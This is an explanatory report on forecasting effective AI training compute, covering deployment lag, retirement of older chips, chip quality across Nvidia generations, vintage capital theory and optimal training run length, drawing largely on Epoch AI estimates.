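# Forecasting effective compute for AI training: hardware lag, older chips and chip quality

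## What a forecast of effective training compute has to count

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to make an AI model. A developer feeds data through a very large set of adjustable numbers, and computers correct those numbers step by step until the output is good enough. This whole process is called a training run. Leading runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and most of those chips come from the American company Nvidia.

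Developers have generally built better models with more compute, so forecasts of AI progress often start with how much compute there will be. Dean (2025) projected in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, that the world's stock of AI chips, measured by processing speed, would grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027. He expected the leading AI company's compute to grow about fortyfold because its share of the stock would roughly quadruple over the same period. Neither figure measures how much training will be done. Estimating that from the stock of chips takes several conversions, and it is easy to overlook one.

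### From FLOP to effective compute

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP/s is how many of these a chip performs each second. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024, is rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or a million billion, for 16-bit numbers.

Physical compute is the number of operations that a training run performs. It does not account for researchers finding ways to get the same model with fewer operations. Software efficiency measures this improvement as the physical compute needed to reach a given level of performance with the methods of a chosen base year, divided by the compute needed with today's methods. If today's methods need a third as much compute, software efficiency is 3. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. It is measured in the FLOP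 that the base year's methods would have needed for the same performance, so a figure for it means little without the base year. Using a single multiplier also assumes that small and large runs gain equally from better methods, which may not be true.

Some writers on hardware use "effective compute" more narrowly, to mean chip capacity discounted for quality, with no adjustment for software. The two usages differ by the software factor, which can be large over several years.

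In words, the accounting is:

> physical compute = the sum, over chip generations, of (number of chips × rated FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds)
>
> effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

A chip generation is a family of chips of one design and period. A chip's rated speed is the manufacturer's figure for how fast it could run if it never had to wait. In a real training run, chips wait for data from memory, for results from other chips, and for engineers to restart the job after a failure. Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve in the run. Dean assumes 40 percent utilisation throughout.

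Suppose a developer runs 20,000 H100s and 10,000 of the newer B200s for 90 days. Dean puts the B200 at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, two and a half times the H100. Suppose also, for illustration, that the engineers get 40 percent of peak performance from the H100s but only 30 percent from the B200s, which they know less well.

| Chip | Number | Rated FLOP/s each | Utilisation | Seconds | Physical compute (FLOP) |
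|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 20,000 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 40% | 7.8 million | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| B200 | 10,000 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 30% | 7.8 million | 5.8 × 10²⁵ |

The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and with a software efficiency of 3 the effective compute is 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The B200s contribute slightly less than half of the total FLOP, even though their combined theoretical performance is 25% higher than that of the other chips in the cluster.

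A forecast needs three hardware corrections, and each changes a different part of the example's calculation. Lag reduces the number of chips in use. If 4,000 of the B200s are still in crates when the run starts, the total falls by 19 percent. Older chips add terms to the sum. A forecaster who counts only the newest generation leaves out the H100s, which supply 52 percent of the compute, while one who adds up every chip since 2020 and never retires any overestimates the total. Chip quality affects both rated speed and utilisation. Applying the H100's 40 percent utilisation to the B200 makes the total 16 percent too high.

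A single training run often uses only one generation of chips, so the sum has one term. According to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s and its later Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000. Older chips still matter indirectly, because a developer that can use them to answer users' requests or run small experiments has more of its new chips free for the big run. The sum over generations therefore describes a developer's whole compute budget better than it describes the compute used for any one model.

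### Sales, stock, fleet and run

Because chips differ so much in speed, forecasters usually count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same total rated speed. Figures in H100e can look comparable even when they count different things. Yearly sales are the chips that vendors deliver in a year. The installed base is every chip sold and not yet retired, whether or not it is running. The operational fleet is the part of that base that is installed, powered and available for work, and a single training run uses part of that fleet. These quantities can differ widely, as they did at Meta around the end of 2024.

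| Quantity | Meta, H100e | Estimate or disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Added during 2024 | about 550,000 | Dean |
| Installed base, end of 2024 | 829,000 | Epoch AI |
| Operational fleet, end of 2024 | 562,000 | Epoch AI |
| Largest training run disclosed in 2025 | 32,000 | Meta, as reported by Epoch AI |

The two middle figures are medians with wide ranges. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the operational fleet is 368,000 to 778,000. Still, the installed base was roughly 26 times the size of the largest run that Meta later disclosed. Mistaking the installed base for the size of the run would cause a far bigger forecasting error than any plausible mistake about utilisation.

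Yearly sales and the installed base are closer in size, at least while sales are growing fast. Dean projected production of 11 million H100e in 2025 and a stock of 18 million at the end of that year. Headline numbers for "global AI compute" tend to be cumulative sales instead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, for example, gives a cumulative figure of more than 15 million H100e. This figure covers chips sold or delivered, so it includes some that aren't yet installed. It may also include some that have been retired, because Epoch AI models no retirements in these counts. Cumulative sales are therefore an upper bound on the installed base.

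An AI lab's fleet can be much smaller than its parent company's installed base. For Google at the end of 2025, Epoch AI starts from 4.98 million H100e owned and counts 69 percent of them as operational, which leaves 3.42 million. Google's cloud customers and other products use much of that. Google DeepMind gets an estimated 1.58 million, a little under a third of what the company owns, though Epoch AI acknowledges that the split involves a lot of guesswork. "Operational" means available for use, and the estimates do not account for the time some chips sit idle, so a forecast still has to adjust for utilisation.

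A single training run uses much less compute than a lab's whole share of the fleet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between research and development and inference, which means running finished models for users. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments, and the rest went to final training runs. There is no strong reason to expect the share for final runs to stay constant, so a forecaster can't simply apply the fleet's growth rate to a training run. Dean projects that leading companies will move compute away from the initial training of models and towards research experiments and generating artificial training data.

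### Nvidia's generations, from A100 to Rubin

Nvidia's recent chip generations are Ampere, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. Chips have a separate rating for each number format, and the ratings below are for 8-bit numbers, in trillions of operations per second. Most of the shipping dates and sales shares come from Epoch AI, and the announcement dates are those of Nvidia's launch events.

| Chip | Announced | First shipped | Volume sales | Rated speed, 8-bit |
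|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (Ampere) | May 2020 | June 2020 | Dominant until late 2022 | 624 |
| H100 (Hopper) | March 2022 | By October 2022 | Well ahead of the A100 by January 2023 | 1,979 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | March 2024 | Late 2024 | Majority by mid-2025 | about 5,000 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | March 2025 | Mid-2025 | Majority by late 2025 | about 5,000 |
| Rubin | January 2026 | Second half of 2026 | Nearly $20 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026 | 17,500 |

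The A100's figure is for whole-number arithmetic. The two Blackwell figures are for the versions in Nvidia's large GB200 and GB300 racks. These versions are rated about 10 percent higher than the standalone chips.

Rubin has only just reached customers in quantity. Nvidia presented it at the CES trade show, with availability due in the second half of 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*). On 26 August, Nvidia (2026) described the platform as still "ramping into full production", with racks running at Microsoft, Google, Oracle and others. The quarter that ended on 25 October was the first with production shipments, and Rubin generated $20 billion, a bit under a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the period (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). Sales of Blackwell Ultra were still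 growing, and $2.4 billion of Hopper products went to China that quarter (NDTV Profit, *Nvidia Q3 Earnings*). Nvidia was therefore selling three generations at once, the oldest of which had first shipped four years earlier.

The values in the last column depend on numerical precision. A Rubin chip equals almost nine H100s at 8 bits but about four at 16 bits, where Nvidia rates it at 4,000 trillion operations per second. For chips that do not exist yet, the rating is itself a forecast. In April 2025, Dean expected Rubin to reach 6,000 trillion at 16 bits, 50% more than Nvidia now lists.

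### What "lag" can mean

A new generation passes through a series of dates, and people measure lag between almost any two of them:

1. the announcement;
2. the first shipment to a customer;
3. volume sales, when the generation brings in a large part of the vendor's revenue;
4. installation, when the chips are powered and available in a data centre;
5. the start of the first large training run on them;
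6. the publication of a model from such a run.

A chip's "release" can mean its announcement or its first shipment. The gap between the two was a month for the A100, which hardly matters, but about seven months for the H100.

The deployment lag is the time between the recorded sale of a chip and its availability in a data centre. Each chip has its own, so a Hopper sold in 2025 had a deployment lag just as the first Hopper did. The release-to-training lag is measured once per generation, from the chip's release to the first large training run that uses it. Two other intervals are longer. A chip's frontier lifespan lasts until the last leading model trained on it is published, and its service life lasts until its owner stops using it for anything, including inference.

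These intervals can differ greatly in length for the same product. Rubin's production shipments began more than half a year after its launch at CES. Tom's Hardware reports Nvidia's claim that its largest cloud customers then had systems in production within about a month, twice as fast as with Blackwell. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024 and shipped the first chips late that year, but overheating racks delayed many installations for months in early 2025. By Epoch AI's estimate, the first 110,000 Blackwell chips at xAI's Colossus 2 site near Memphis were online by October 2025. That was nineteen months after the announcement, with any training run and any published model still to come. In autumn 2025, "the Blackwell lag" could therefore have meant a few weeks or a year and a half, depending on which interval was measured.

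The deployment lag is the relevant lag for converting chip sales into a fleet, and it starts when the vendor records the sale. Vendors record revenue on delivery, and the buyer may be a firm that assembles servers, so a chip can count as sold while it is in storage, in transit or waiting for a rack. Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters, but says that detailed evidence is lacking.

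A forecast that starts from electricity has less need of this correction, because power in use implies chips already running. OpenAI disclosed its capacity at the end of 2025 in terms of power, as 1.9 gigawatts. The lag still affects such a forecast, because the longer it is, the more of that power must have gone to Hoppers instead of the more efficient Blackwells. In Epoch AI's model, uncertainty about the lag alone moves OpenAI's computing speed per unit of power between 0.83 and 1.16 times the central estimate.

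## Theory: how growth determines the weight of lag and old chips

How much deployment lag and older chips matter to a forecast depends mostly on how fast sales have been growing. Faster growth makes chips from four years ago a smaller share of the total and chips still waiting to be installed a larger share. Simple algebra shows how big each effect is. The worked examples use round numbers for growth rates, lags and service lives, so their results are only illustrative. Where a number is somebody's estimate, the text names the source.

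### Machines of different ages

Economists worked out this kind of accounting for factory machinery. In the standard growth models of the 1950s, technical progress made machines of every age more productive at once. Robert Solow, who had built the best known of those models, objected in 1960 that most innovations have no effect until firms buy new equipment that contains them. *Accounting for Growth* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 2001) describes his alternative, in which the capital stock is a weighted sum of past investments. Each year's investment, minus whatever has worn out since, is weighted by the quality of the machines on sale that year. Economists call this a vintage capital model because it classifies machines by year.

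If we replace investment with the number of chips sold, and quality with speed relative to an H100, Solow's sum becomes the installed base in H100e:

> installed base = the sum, over past years, of (chips sold that year × H100e per chip × share still in service)

The formula assumes that machines of different ages are perfect substitutes, so that two and a half H100s are as good as one B200. This assumption is safer for a developer's whole compute budget than for a single training run.

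Economists call progress in chip design "embodied" because only new chips benefit from it, whereas better training methods can also run on chips that are already installed. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economics of automation, makes the same distinction.

The age of capital matters more for AI chips than for ordinary machinery because the chips improve much faster. Greenwood and Jovanovic quote Edward Denison's 1964 claim that the question of embodiment was "of little importance for policy in the United States". He had calculated that making the country's capital a year younger or older would hardly change output. His result is plausible for ordinary machinery. Greenwood and Jovanovic estimate from falling prices that American equipment improved by about 4 percent a year after the war, so equipment a year older was about 4 percent worse. Dean's figures imply that AI chips improved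 by nearly 60 percent a year between the H100 and the B200, which came two years later.

### The age structure of the installed base

Suppose that sales, measured in H100e, have always grown by a factor G each year. The running total of sales has then grown by G each year as well. The chips that are more than a year old today are exactly the chips that vendors had already sold a year ago, and the running total a year ago was 1/G of today's. If nobody retires anything, then, chips over a year old make up 1/G of the installed base. Going back a years means dividing by G a times:

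> share of the installed base older than a years = G^(−a)

For example, if G = 2.5 and vendors sell 250 units this year, they sold 100 last year, 40 the year before, 16 the year before that, and so on. The total is about 417 units, of which about 167, or 40 percent, are more than a year old.

| Age of chips (illustration) | Share if sales grow 2.5-fold a year | Share if sales grow 1.3-fold a year |
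|---|---|---|
| Over 1 year | 40% | 77% |
| Over 2 years | 16% | 59% |
| Over 4 years | 2.6% | 35% |

The bottom row matters most for retirement. If every chip leaves service after four years and a forecaster forgets to remove it, the estimated installed base is about 3 percent too large in the boom and 54 percent too large at the slower growth rate. Mistakes about retirement therefore matter little while sales are booming, but a lot after a long slowdown.

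The change takes years, because the chips sold during the boom have to get old first. Suppose sales grow 2.5-fold a year and then growth drops abruptly to 1.3-fold. When growth slows, chips over four years old make up 2.6 percent of all chips sold to date. Their share rises to 13 percent after four years and 29 percent after eight. A model that ignores retirement would therefore still look accurate for some time after fast growth ended.

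Real sales don't grow at a constant rate, but if no chips are retired, the share over *a* years old is still cumulative sales up to *a* years ago divided by cumulative sales today. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Google owned 1.36 million H100e of chips at the end of 2024 and 4.98 million a year later, so 27 percent of the later total was over a year old under that assumption. Meta's total went from 829,000 to 2.31 million, which makes its share 36 percent.

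Under constant growth, the mix of machine ages stays the same. Old machines then keep the average quality of the stock a fixed proportion below that of the newest machines, and growth is the same as it would be without them. In *Some Recent Developments in the Theory of Production* (1967), Solow called it a major intellectual puzzle that embodiment seemed so obvious for a single machine but explained so little in statistical models of whole economies. He asked, "Can we be that close to a steady state?" If the economy was close to one, a model that ignored machine ages would have fitted nearly as well, which may explain the puzzle.

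Research on vintage models collapsed at the end of the 1960s. *Vintage Capital Growth Theory*, by Boucekkine, de la Croix and Licandro, attributes the collapse to the dispute over embodiment and the technical difficulty of the models. Research revived in the 1990s. *Vintage Capital* (2018), a dictionary article by the same three economists, connects the revival with Robert Gordon's 1990 work on the prices of durable goods, which strengthened the case for Solow's view of investment. AI chips are about as far from a steady state as capital goods get, so the cases where the age mix changes matter most.

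### Share of chips and share of compute

"The share of older chips" can mean their share of the number of chips or their share of the compute, which is smaller when newer chips are faster. Suppose the number of chips sold grows 1.7-fold a year and the H100e sold grow 2.5-fold. The age formula works for both, with G = 1.7 for the number of chips and G = 2.5 for compute. Chips over two years old are then 1.7^(−2), or 35 percent, of the chips and 2.5^(−2), or 16 percent, of the compute.

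The opposite mistake is to multiply the number of installed chips by the speed of a new one. At these growth rates, the average installed chip is only 58 percent as fast as the average chip now being sold, so this would overstate total compute by more than 70 percent.

Older chips' share of electricity usually falls between their share of the chip count and their share of compute. Epoch AI puts the server power of an H100 at 1,275 watts. A GB200, the rack version of the B200, uses 1,833 watts and supplies 2.53 H100e. In a data centre with equal numbers of each, the H100s would make up half the chips, use 41 percent of the power and supply 28 percent of the compute.

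### A fixed deployment lag

In Solow's 1960 model, a machine starts producing as soon as someone buys it. Greenwood and Jovanovic add delays in the spread of new technology and time for users to learn it, partly to explain why American productivity growth slowed after 1973 even though invention continued. For chips, the corresponding delay is the deployment lag.

Suppose every chip takes L years to get from sale to service. The operational fleet today is then whatever vendors had sold up to L years ago, so the age formula can be reused with L in place of a:

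> operational share of the installed base = G^(−L)

| Deployment lag (illustration) | Share running if sales grow 2.5-fold a year | Share running if sales grow 1.3-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half a quarter | 89% | 97% |
| One quarter | 80% | 94% |
| Two quarters | 63% | 88% |
| One year | 40% | 77% |

In a boom, the fleet is 89 percent of the chips sold if the lag is half a quarter and 63 percent if it is two quarters, the two ends of Epoch AI's range. At 1.3-fold growth, the choice between them makes little difference. Lag therefore matters most in a boom, when the retirement of old chips matters least.

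Epoch AI calculates the operational share in essentially the same way, dividing the stock one lag earlier by the current stock, but it uses estimated sales histories instead of assuming constant growth. Google's owned compute grew about 3.7-fold during 2025, so with a one-quarter lag the formula implies that 72 percent was running, close to Epoch AI's median of 69 percent. For Meta, the formula gives 77 percent and Epoch AI estimates 74 percent. These results show that the constant-growth formula is a good approximation of Epoch AI's calculation, but they are not evidence about the lag itself, which both calculations assume.

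A constant lag lowers the level of the fleet but not its growth rate. If the installed base grows 2.5-fold a year and 80 percent of it is always running, the running fleet also grows 2.5-fold a year and reaches any given size about three months after the installed base does. A forecast of when some threshold will be crossed therefore only needs to be moved three months later.

The lag also makes the fleet older than the installed base, because the missing chips are all new. With a lag of one quarter and 2.5-fold annual growth, chips sold more than a year ago are 40 percent of the installed base but 50 percent of the fleet. This is another reason to be careful about assuming that a developer mostly runs the generation that currently dominates sales.

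### When the lag or the growth rate changes

The fleet's growth rate changes when the lag changes. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, as before, and the lag lengthens from one quarter to two over a year, the fleet grows only 2.0-fold that year. If the lag shortens back to one quarter the following year, the fleet grows 3.1-fold. Someone who counted only running chips would see growth slow and then speed up, even though sales grew at a constant rate. If the lag lengthened by a day every day, no new chips would start up.

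Something like this probably happened in early 2025, when overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations. Epoch AI concludes that the ratio of deployed to sold chips was unusually low in the first half of that year. It also argues that such episodes should be temporary, because customers may stockpile chips they can't install to secure their place in the queue, but they can't afford to do so for long. A persistent bottleneck would eventually reduce vendors' sales, so continued strong sales are some evidence, in hindsight, that the industry did not have a severe bottleneck. The argument is less useful during a bottleneck, when forecasters would most want such evidence.

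With a fixed lag, the fleet grows at the rate the installed base was growing one lag earlier. So when sales growth slows, the operational share rises, although nobody is installing chips any faster. In Epoch AI's medians for Meta, the operational share rises from 68 percent at the end of 2024 to 74 percent at the end of 2025, and the fleet grows 3.1-fold while the installed base grows 2.8-fold. Epoch AI assumes the same range of lags for both dates, so these figures are not evidence that Meta installed chips faster.

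### Uneven lags

Chips don't all wait equally long, and applying one typical lag to all of them gives the wrong answer. Epoch AI illustrates the problem with a deliberately extreme case, in which two thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest start almost at once. Epoch AI doesn't attach a growth rate to it, but with 2.5-fold growth the sum is short. All of the quick third is running. Of the slow two thirds, only the chips sold more than a year ago are running, which is 40 percent of them:

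> share running = 1/3 + (2/3 × 40%) = 60%

Applying a one-year lag to every chip, because most chips wait a year, would give 40 percent. Using the average lag of eight months gives 54 percent, which is closer but still too low.

Averaging the lags before calculating the operational share always gives too low a figure when sales are growing, because the share falls steeply over the first months of lag and then flattens out. A lag of eight months lowers the share by 46 percentage points, and extending the lag to a year lowers it by only another 14. The chips that start early therefore raise the total by more than the late ones lower it. In the example, the third of chips that start earliest make up 56 percent of the running fleet. The correct method is to calculate the operational share for each group of chips and then average the shares.

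The error from using the average lag depends on how uneven the lags are. If half of the chips have a lag of half a quarter and the other half have a lag of one and a half quarters, the true share running is 80.1 percent and the average lag gives 79.5 percent, a difference too small to correct for in a forecast. Slower growth also shrinks the error. At 1.3-fold growth, even Epoch AI's extreme case has 85 percent running, and the average lag gives 84 percent. The correction is worth making only if growth is fast and a substantial minority of chips waits much longer than the rest, for instance because a building has no power yet.

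### Two rules for retirement

Forecasters commonly use one of two simple rules for chip retirement. Under a constant yearly loss, a fixed percentage of the installed base disappears each year, regardless of age. *GATE* uses this rule with a loss of around 30 percent a year. Under a fixed service life, every chip works until a certain age and then stops.

Constant loss and fixed life can be compared fairly if both have the same average life, here four years. With constant loss, chips then disappear continuously at 25 percent of the remaining base per year. Out of 100 new chips, 78 are left after one year and 37 after four. With a fixed life, all 100 last exactly four years.

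If sales are flat, both rules give an installed base of four years' worth of sales. If sales are growing, the constant loss gives a smaller base, because it also removes new chips, and in a boom most chips are new. At 2.5-fold growth, 97 percent of all the H100e ever sold are still in service under the fixed life and 79 percent under the constant loss. At 1.3-fold growth, the figures are 65 and 51 percent. The constant loss makes the base about a fifth smaller in both cases. The earlier conclusion that retirement hardly matters in a boom therefore depends on chips having a reasonably long life, and retirement would matter a good deal if a quarter of them were lost every year from the first day.

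The rules differ more sharply in timing. Suppose sales grow 2.5-fold a year and then stay constant.

| Year (illustration) | Retirements as a share of that year's sales, constant loss | Retirements as a share of that year's sales, fixed life |
|---|---|---|
| Last year of the boom | 21% | 3% |
| First flat year | 30% | 4% |
| Second | 46% | 10% |
| Third | 58% | 26% |
| Fourth | 67% | 65% |
| Fifth | 74% | 100% |

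Under the fixed life, almost no chips retire for two years. Then the large purchases from the end of the boom reach four years old in quick succession and retire. The installed base grows 3.8-fold over the four years of flat sales and then stops growing, because each new chip replaces an old one. Under the constant loss, the base grows 3.3-fold over the same four years and is still growing by 9 percent in the fifth. The two rules give quite different forecasts of compute after a slowdown, even if the forecaster knows sales and the average service life exactly.

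Neither rule describes how owners decide when to retire hardware. Random breakdowns look roughly like a constant loss, but owners also switch off machines that still work. Solow describes a version of the vintage model, by David Levhari, in which firms eventually retire old capital "for economic reasons". Labour is the scarce input in that model, so firms retire an old machine when the worker who runs it would be worth more elsewhere. In a data centre, the scarce input may well be electricity. By Epoch AI's figures, a GB200 supplies about 1.8 times as much compute per watt of server power as an H100, so an owner who has run out of power but can get new chips has a reason to scrap working H100s. An owner with spare power and a long wait for new chips has a reason to keep them. Service life would then depend on the supply of power and new chips, and a forecast that fixes it in advance could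 be too high or too low.

Retirement for economic reasons also makes prices a poor measure of how much compute old chips supply. Whelan's *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity* criticises the official American statistics for measuring the stock of computers by how fast they lose value with age. A computer loses value partly because buyers expect its owner to retire it once better models make it obsolete, but until then it can be as productive as ever. An H100 that has lost half its resale price still supplies one H100e. Newer chips already count for more H100e because they are faster, so marking down old chips for being slower by comparison would count the same progress twice.

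## Training records: which chips trained the leading models, and when

The four-year service life in those examples was an assumption. Developers sometimes publish which chips they used to train a model, and these statements show how soon a new design enters the largest training runs and how long it stays there. Developers may then use the chips for years to answer users' requests, which these statements don't cover.

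### How long a design stays at the frontier

Epoch AI measured frontier lifespans by joining two of its databases. One lists notable AI models with their publication dates, training compute and chips, and the other lists chip designs with their release dates. A model counted as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was published. A chip design's lifespan ran from its release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. Epoch AI left out consumer graphics cards and, in the four cases where a model used more than one design, counted every design.

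The joined data covered 14 chip designs. Epoch AI excluded two that had trained a frontier model published within the previous seven months, because they might still be in use. It split the other twelve at the V100, the Nvidia chip that preceded the A100. Designs from the V100 onwards had trained an average of 9.3 frontier models each, compared with 2.1 for earlier designs, so the later group is a better guide to industrial-scale training.

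| Designs and models | Number of designs | Median lifespan | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 and newer, frontier models | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3 to 4.5 years |
| Before the V100, frontier models | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6 to 3.7 years |
| V100 and newer, all notable models | 9 | 2.1 years | 0.3 to 6.5 years |

The last row uses a looser definition. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts a model as notable if, for example, it advanced the state of the art, had over a million monthly users or cost over a million dollars to develop. The median is lower, even though smaller projects might be expected to keep old chips for longer, because the looser definition brings in unpopular chip designs that a few developers tried and soon dropped.

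The median of 3.9 years is counted from a design's release, and most chips are sold later. If the H100, released in September 2022, matches the median, the last leading model trained on it would appear around August 2026. An H100 delivered in January 2024 would therefore have about two and a half years of possible frontier work. The experts interviewed for CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) may have been thinking of individual chips when they gave a shorter figure, 18 months to three years, for how long AI chips can be used to train language models. A forecaster who removes each chip from frontier work 3.9 years after its own sale will count too many chips as still available for that work.

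Five designs is a very small sample. If they were drawn at random from all the designs that matter, there would be a 94 percent chance that the true median lay between the shortest and longest observed lifespans, which are more than two years apart. But the sample isn't random, because Epoch AI left out designs that are still in use. These will outlast designs of the same age that have already fallen out of use, so excluding them biases the median downwards.

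The seven-month rule has a similar problem. Epoch AI chose seven months because 95 percent of the gaps between successive frontier runs on the same chip design were no longer than that. But a design that trained nine frontier models has eight gaps. If each gap independently has a 5 percent chance of exceeding seven months, about a third of such designs would have at least one gap that long. The rule is reliable for a chip that hasn't trained a frontier model in years, but much less so for one that has only just passed seven months.

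Missing data could also affect the results. Epoch AI counts 149 frontier models in one place and 88 in another and doesn't explain the difference. Its averages per chip design imply only 60 to 80 model-chip pairings, which fits the smaller figure better. It identified the chips used for 64 of the 88 models and judged that 15 of the other 24 could not affect the results. The remaining nine are 10 percent of the 88, and Epoch AI expects any effect to be small. But a chip's lifespan is measured to the last model trained on it, so a single unidentified late run on an old chip could lengthen one of the five lifespans by months.

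Publication dates have the opposite effect, because they come after training ends. The gap is usually weeks or months, but it was seven months for GPT-4, which is large when lifespans differ by at most about two years.

### From release to the first large run

Developers rarely publish the date a training run started. For *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) needed these dates to estimate how much value chips had lost before training began. When a start date was unknown, they took the model's publication date and subtracted 60 days for evaluation and writing, then the length of the run. If they didn't know the length, they used 33 days, the median in their data.

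The table applies the default of 93 days to one early large model per chip. TPUs are Google's own AI chips.

| Chip | Released | Early large model | Published | Release to publication | Release to inferred start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (32 GB) | March 2018 | GPT-3 | May 2020 | 26 months | 23 months |
| A100 | May 2020 | Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 17 months | 14 months |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | PaLM | April 2022 | 3 to 15 months | 0 to 12 months |
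| H100 | September 2022 | Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 14 months | 11 months |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | Late 2024 | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | about 14 months | about 11 months |

The release dates come from Cottier and colleagues, except the GB200's, which is the date of its first shipment. The developers of the four older models named the chips in their reports. All the starting dates are inferred and can be wrong by months. For example, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and published it in March 2023, so the default gap of 60 days would have been about five months too short. Somebody may also have used one of these chips for an earlier large run, in which case the true lag is shorter than the table lists.

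The lag also depends on the starting point. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) dates the start of mass H100 deployment to about January 2023 in one passage and about May 2023 in another. Counting from mass deployment shortens the H100's lag to the inferred start of training from eleven months to between three and seven.

Blackwell's record is more detailed, but the date of its first large training run depends heavily on what counts as large. On 20 August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that nobody had yet completed a large-scale training run on the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips. The software was immature and the hardware unreliable. They thought Blackwell was only slightly slower to get going than earlier generations, which agrees with the table. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December, and Nvidia said OpenAI had trained it on a mix of Hopper and GB200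 systems. GPT-5.3-Codex followed in February, and Nvidia said it was "trained and served entirely" on GB200. OpenAI's own wording was that it had trained the model "with" those systems, according to Neowin's *OpenAI debuts GPT-5.3-Codex*.

Neither company separated the expensive initial training from the later rounds that adapt a model to particular tasks. If OpenAI built GPT-5.3-Codex on top of an older model, the first full run on Blackwell came later than the table implies.

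GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, is a clearer case. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, in an interview quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified them as Grace Blackwell chips. Using the GB200's figure of 2.53 H100e per chip, 100,000 of them equal about 250,000 H100e, roughly sixteen times the cluster that trained Llama 3 405B. Training may have been under way by 12 March 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was training a model at its site in Abilene, Texas. The web page *GPT 6* reports his remark, but its identification of the model as GPT-6 is a guess.

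The first leading model trained on Blackwell came out about 14 months after the chip's first shipments if GPT-5.3-Codex counts, and about 21 months after if only Astra does. Rubin's production shipments began in the quarter to October 2026. If Rubin follows the same pattern, the first leading model trained on it should appear between late 2027 and mid-2028. A forecast of the largest runs in 2027 should therefore assume that most of them use Blackwell.

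### The argument for waiting

A developer can also choose to wait for better chips. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out how long the wait should be. In their model, a developer with a fixed budget must finish training by time T and chooses a start time S. On the start date it buys the best hardware on the market and keeps it until the end:

> compute per dollar = H(S) × (T − S)

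H(S) is the computing speed a dollar buys at time S, and it grows at a continuous rate g per year. Delaying the start improves the hardware at rate g but uses up the time left before the deadline T at rate 1/(T − S). Waiting is worthwhile as long as g is larger. The two rates are equal when T − S = 1/g, so the best run length is 1/g, whatever the deadline.

Budgets and software efficiency also grow during the wait, and in the basic model their growth rates simply add to g.

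| What improves during the wait | g per year | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.281 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and software | 0.822 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, software and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

Suppose the deadline is three years away and both hardware and software are improving. A developer that starts immediately gets 3 units of effective compute per dollar. One that waits 21 months and trains for the remaining 15 months gets about 5.3.

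If the developer can add chips during the run, it has no reason to delay for a bigger budget, because it can buy new chips whenever new money arrives. With hardware and budgets growing, the best length then goes back to 3.6 years. However, a developer may have to settle on its software and training method at the start. Sevilla and colleagues added that case in 2026 and got a best length of 10.2 months.

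These results are upper limits on run length, and therefore on the number of seconds in the formula for physical compute. Epoch AI has since updated the hardware-and-software case. With algorithms improving threefold a year and hardware price-performance improving 1.35-fold, the best run length is 8.6 months (90 percent interval 6.1 to 14.2). Training times for leading language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend they would reach the limit around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029). Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, compute will grow more slowly unless developers add chips faster.

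Better chips are a fairly small part of the reason to wait. In the updated figures, hardware accounts for only about a fifth of the combined growth rate and algorithms for the rest. Effective compute per dollar also changes little near the optimal run length. By the same formula, a six-month run gets 94 percent of the maximum and a three-month run gets 67 percent. A developer that wants to publish before its competitors could reasonably accept that loss.

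### What developers did in practice

In spring 2023, students from the Harvard AI Safety Team, mentored by Epoch AI researchers, compared the model with real training runs. They began with 746 runs but could use only 95 in most of the analysis, mainly because they didn't know how long the others had lasted. The longest run lasted six months, which exceeded only the lowest of the model's limits on run length, 5.4 months. That limit assumed faster algorithmic progress than the original report did. At the report's original rate of progress, the limit is 6.5 months.

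The model was much less accurate about how developers behave. It assumes that they buy the best chips available when they start a run, but the average run used a chip released 2.5 years earlier. These older chips delivered roughly half the computing speed per dollar of the best hardware then on sale. For runs above 10²⁰ FLOP, the average age was three years. If developers were trading run length against hardware quality, shorter runs should have used better chips. The students found no such pattern within individual years, except in 2016, for which they had four data points. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, told them that hardware arrives in jumps too unpredictable to plan around.

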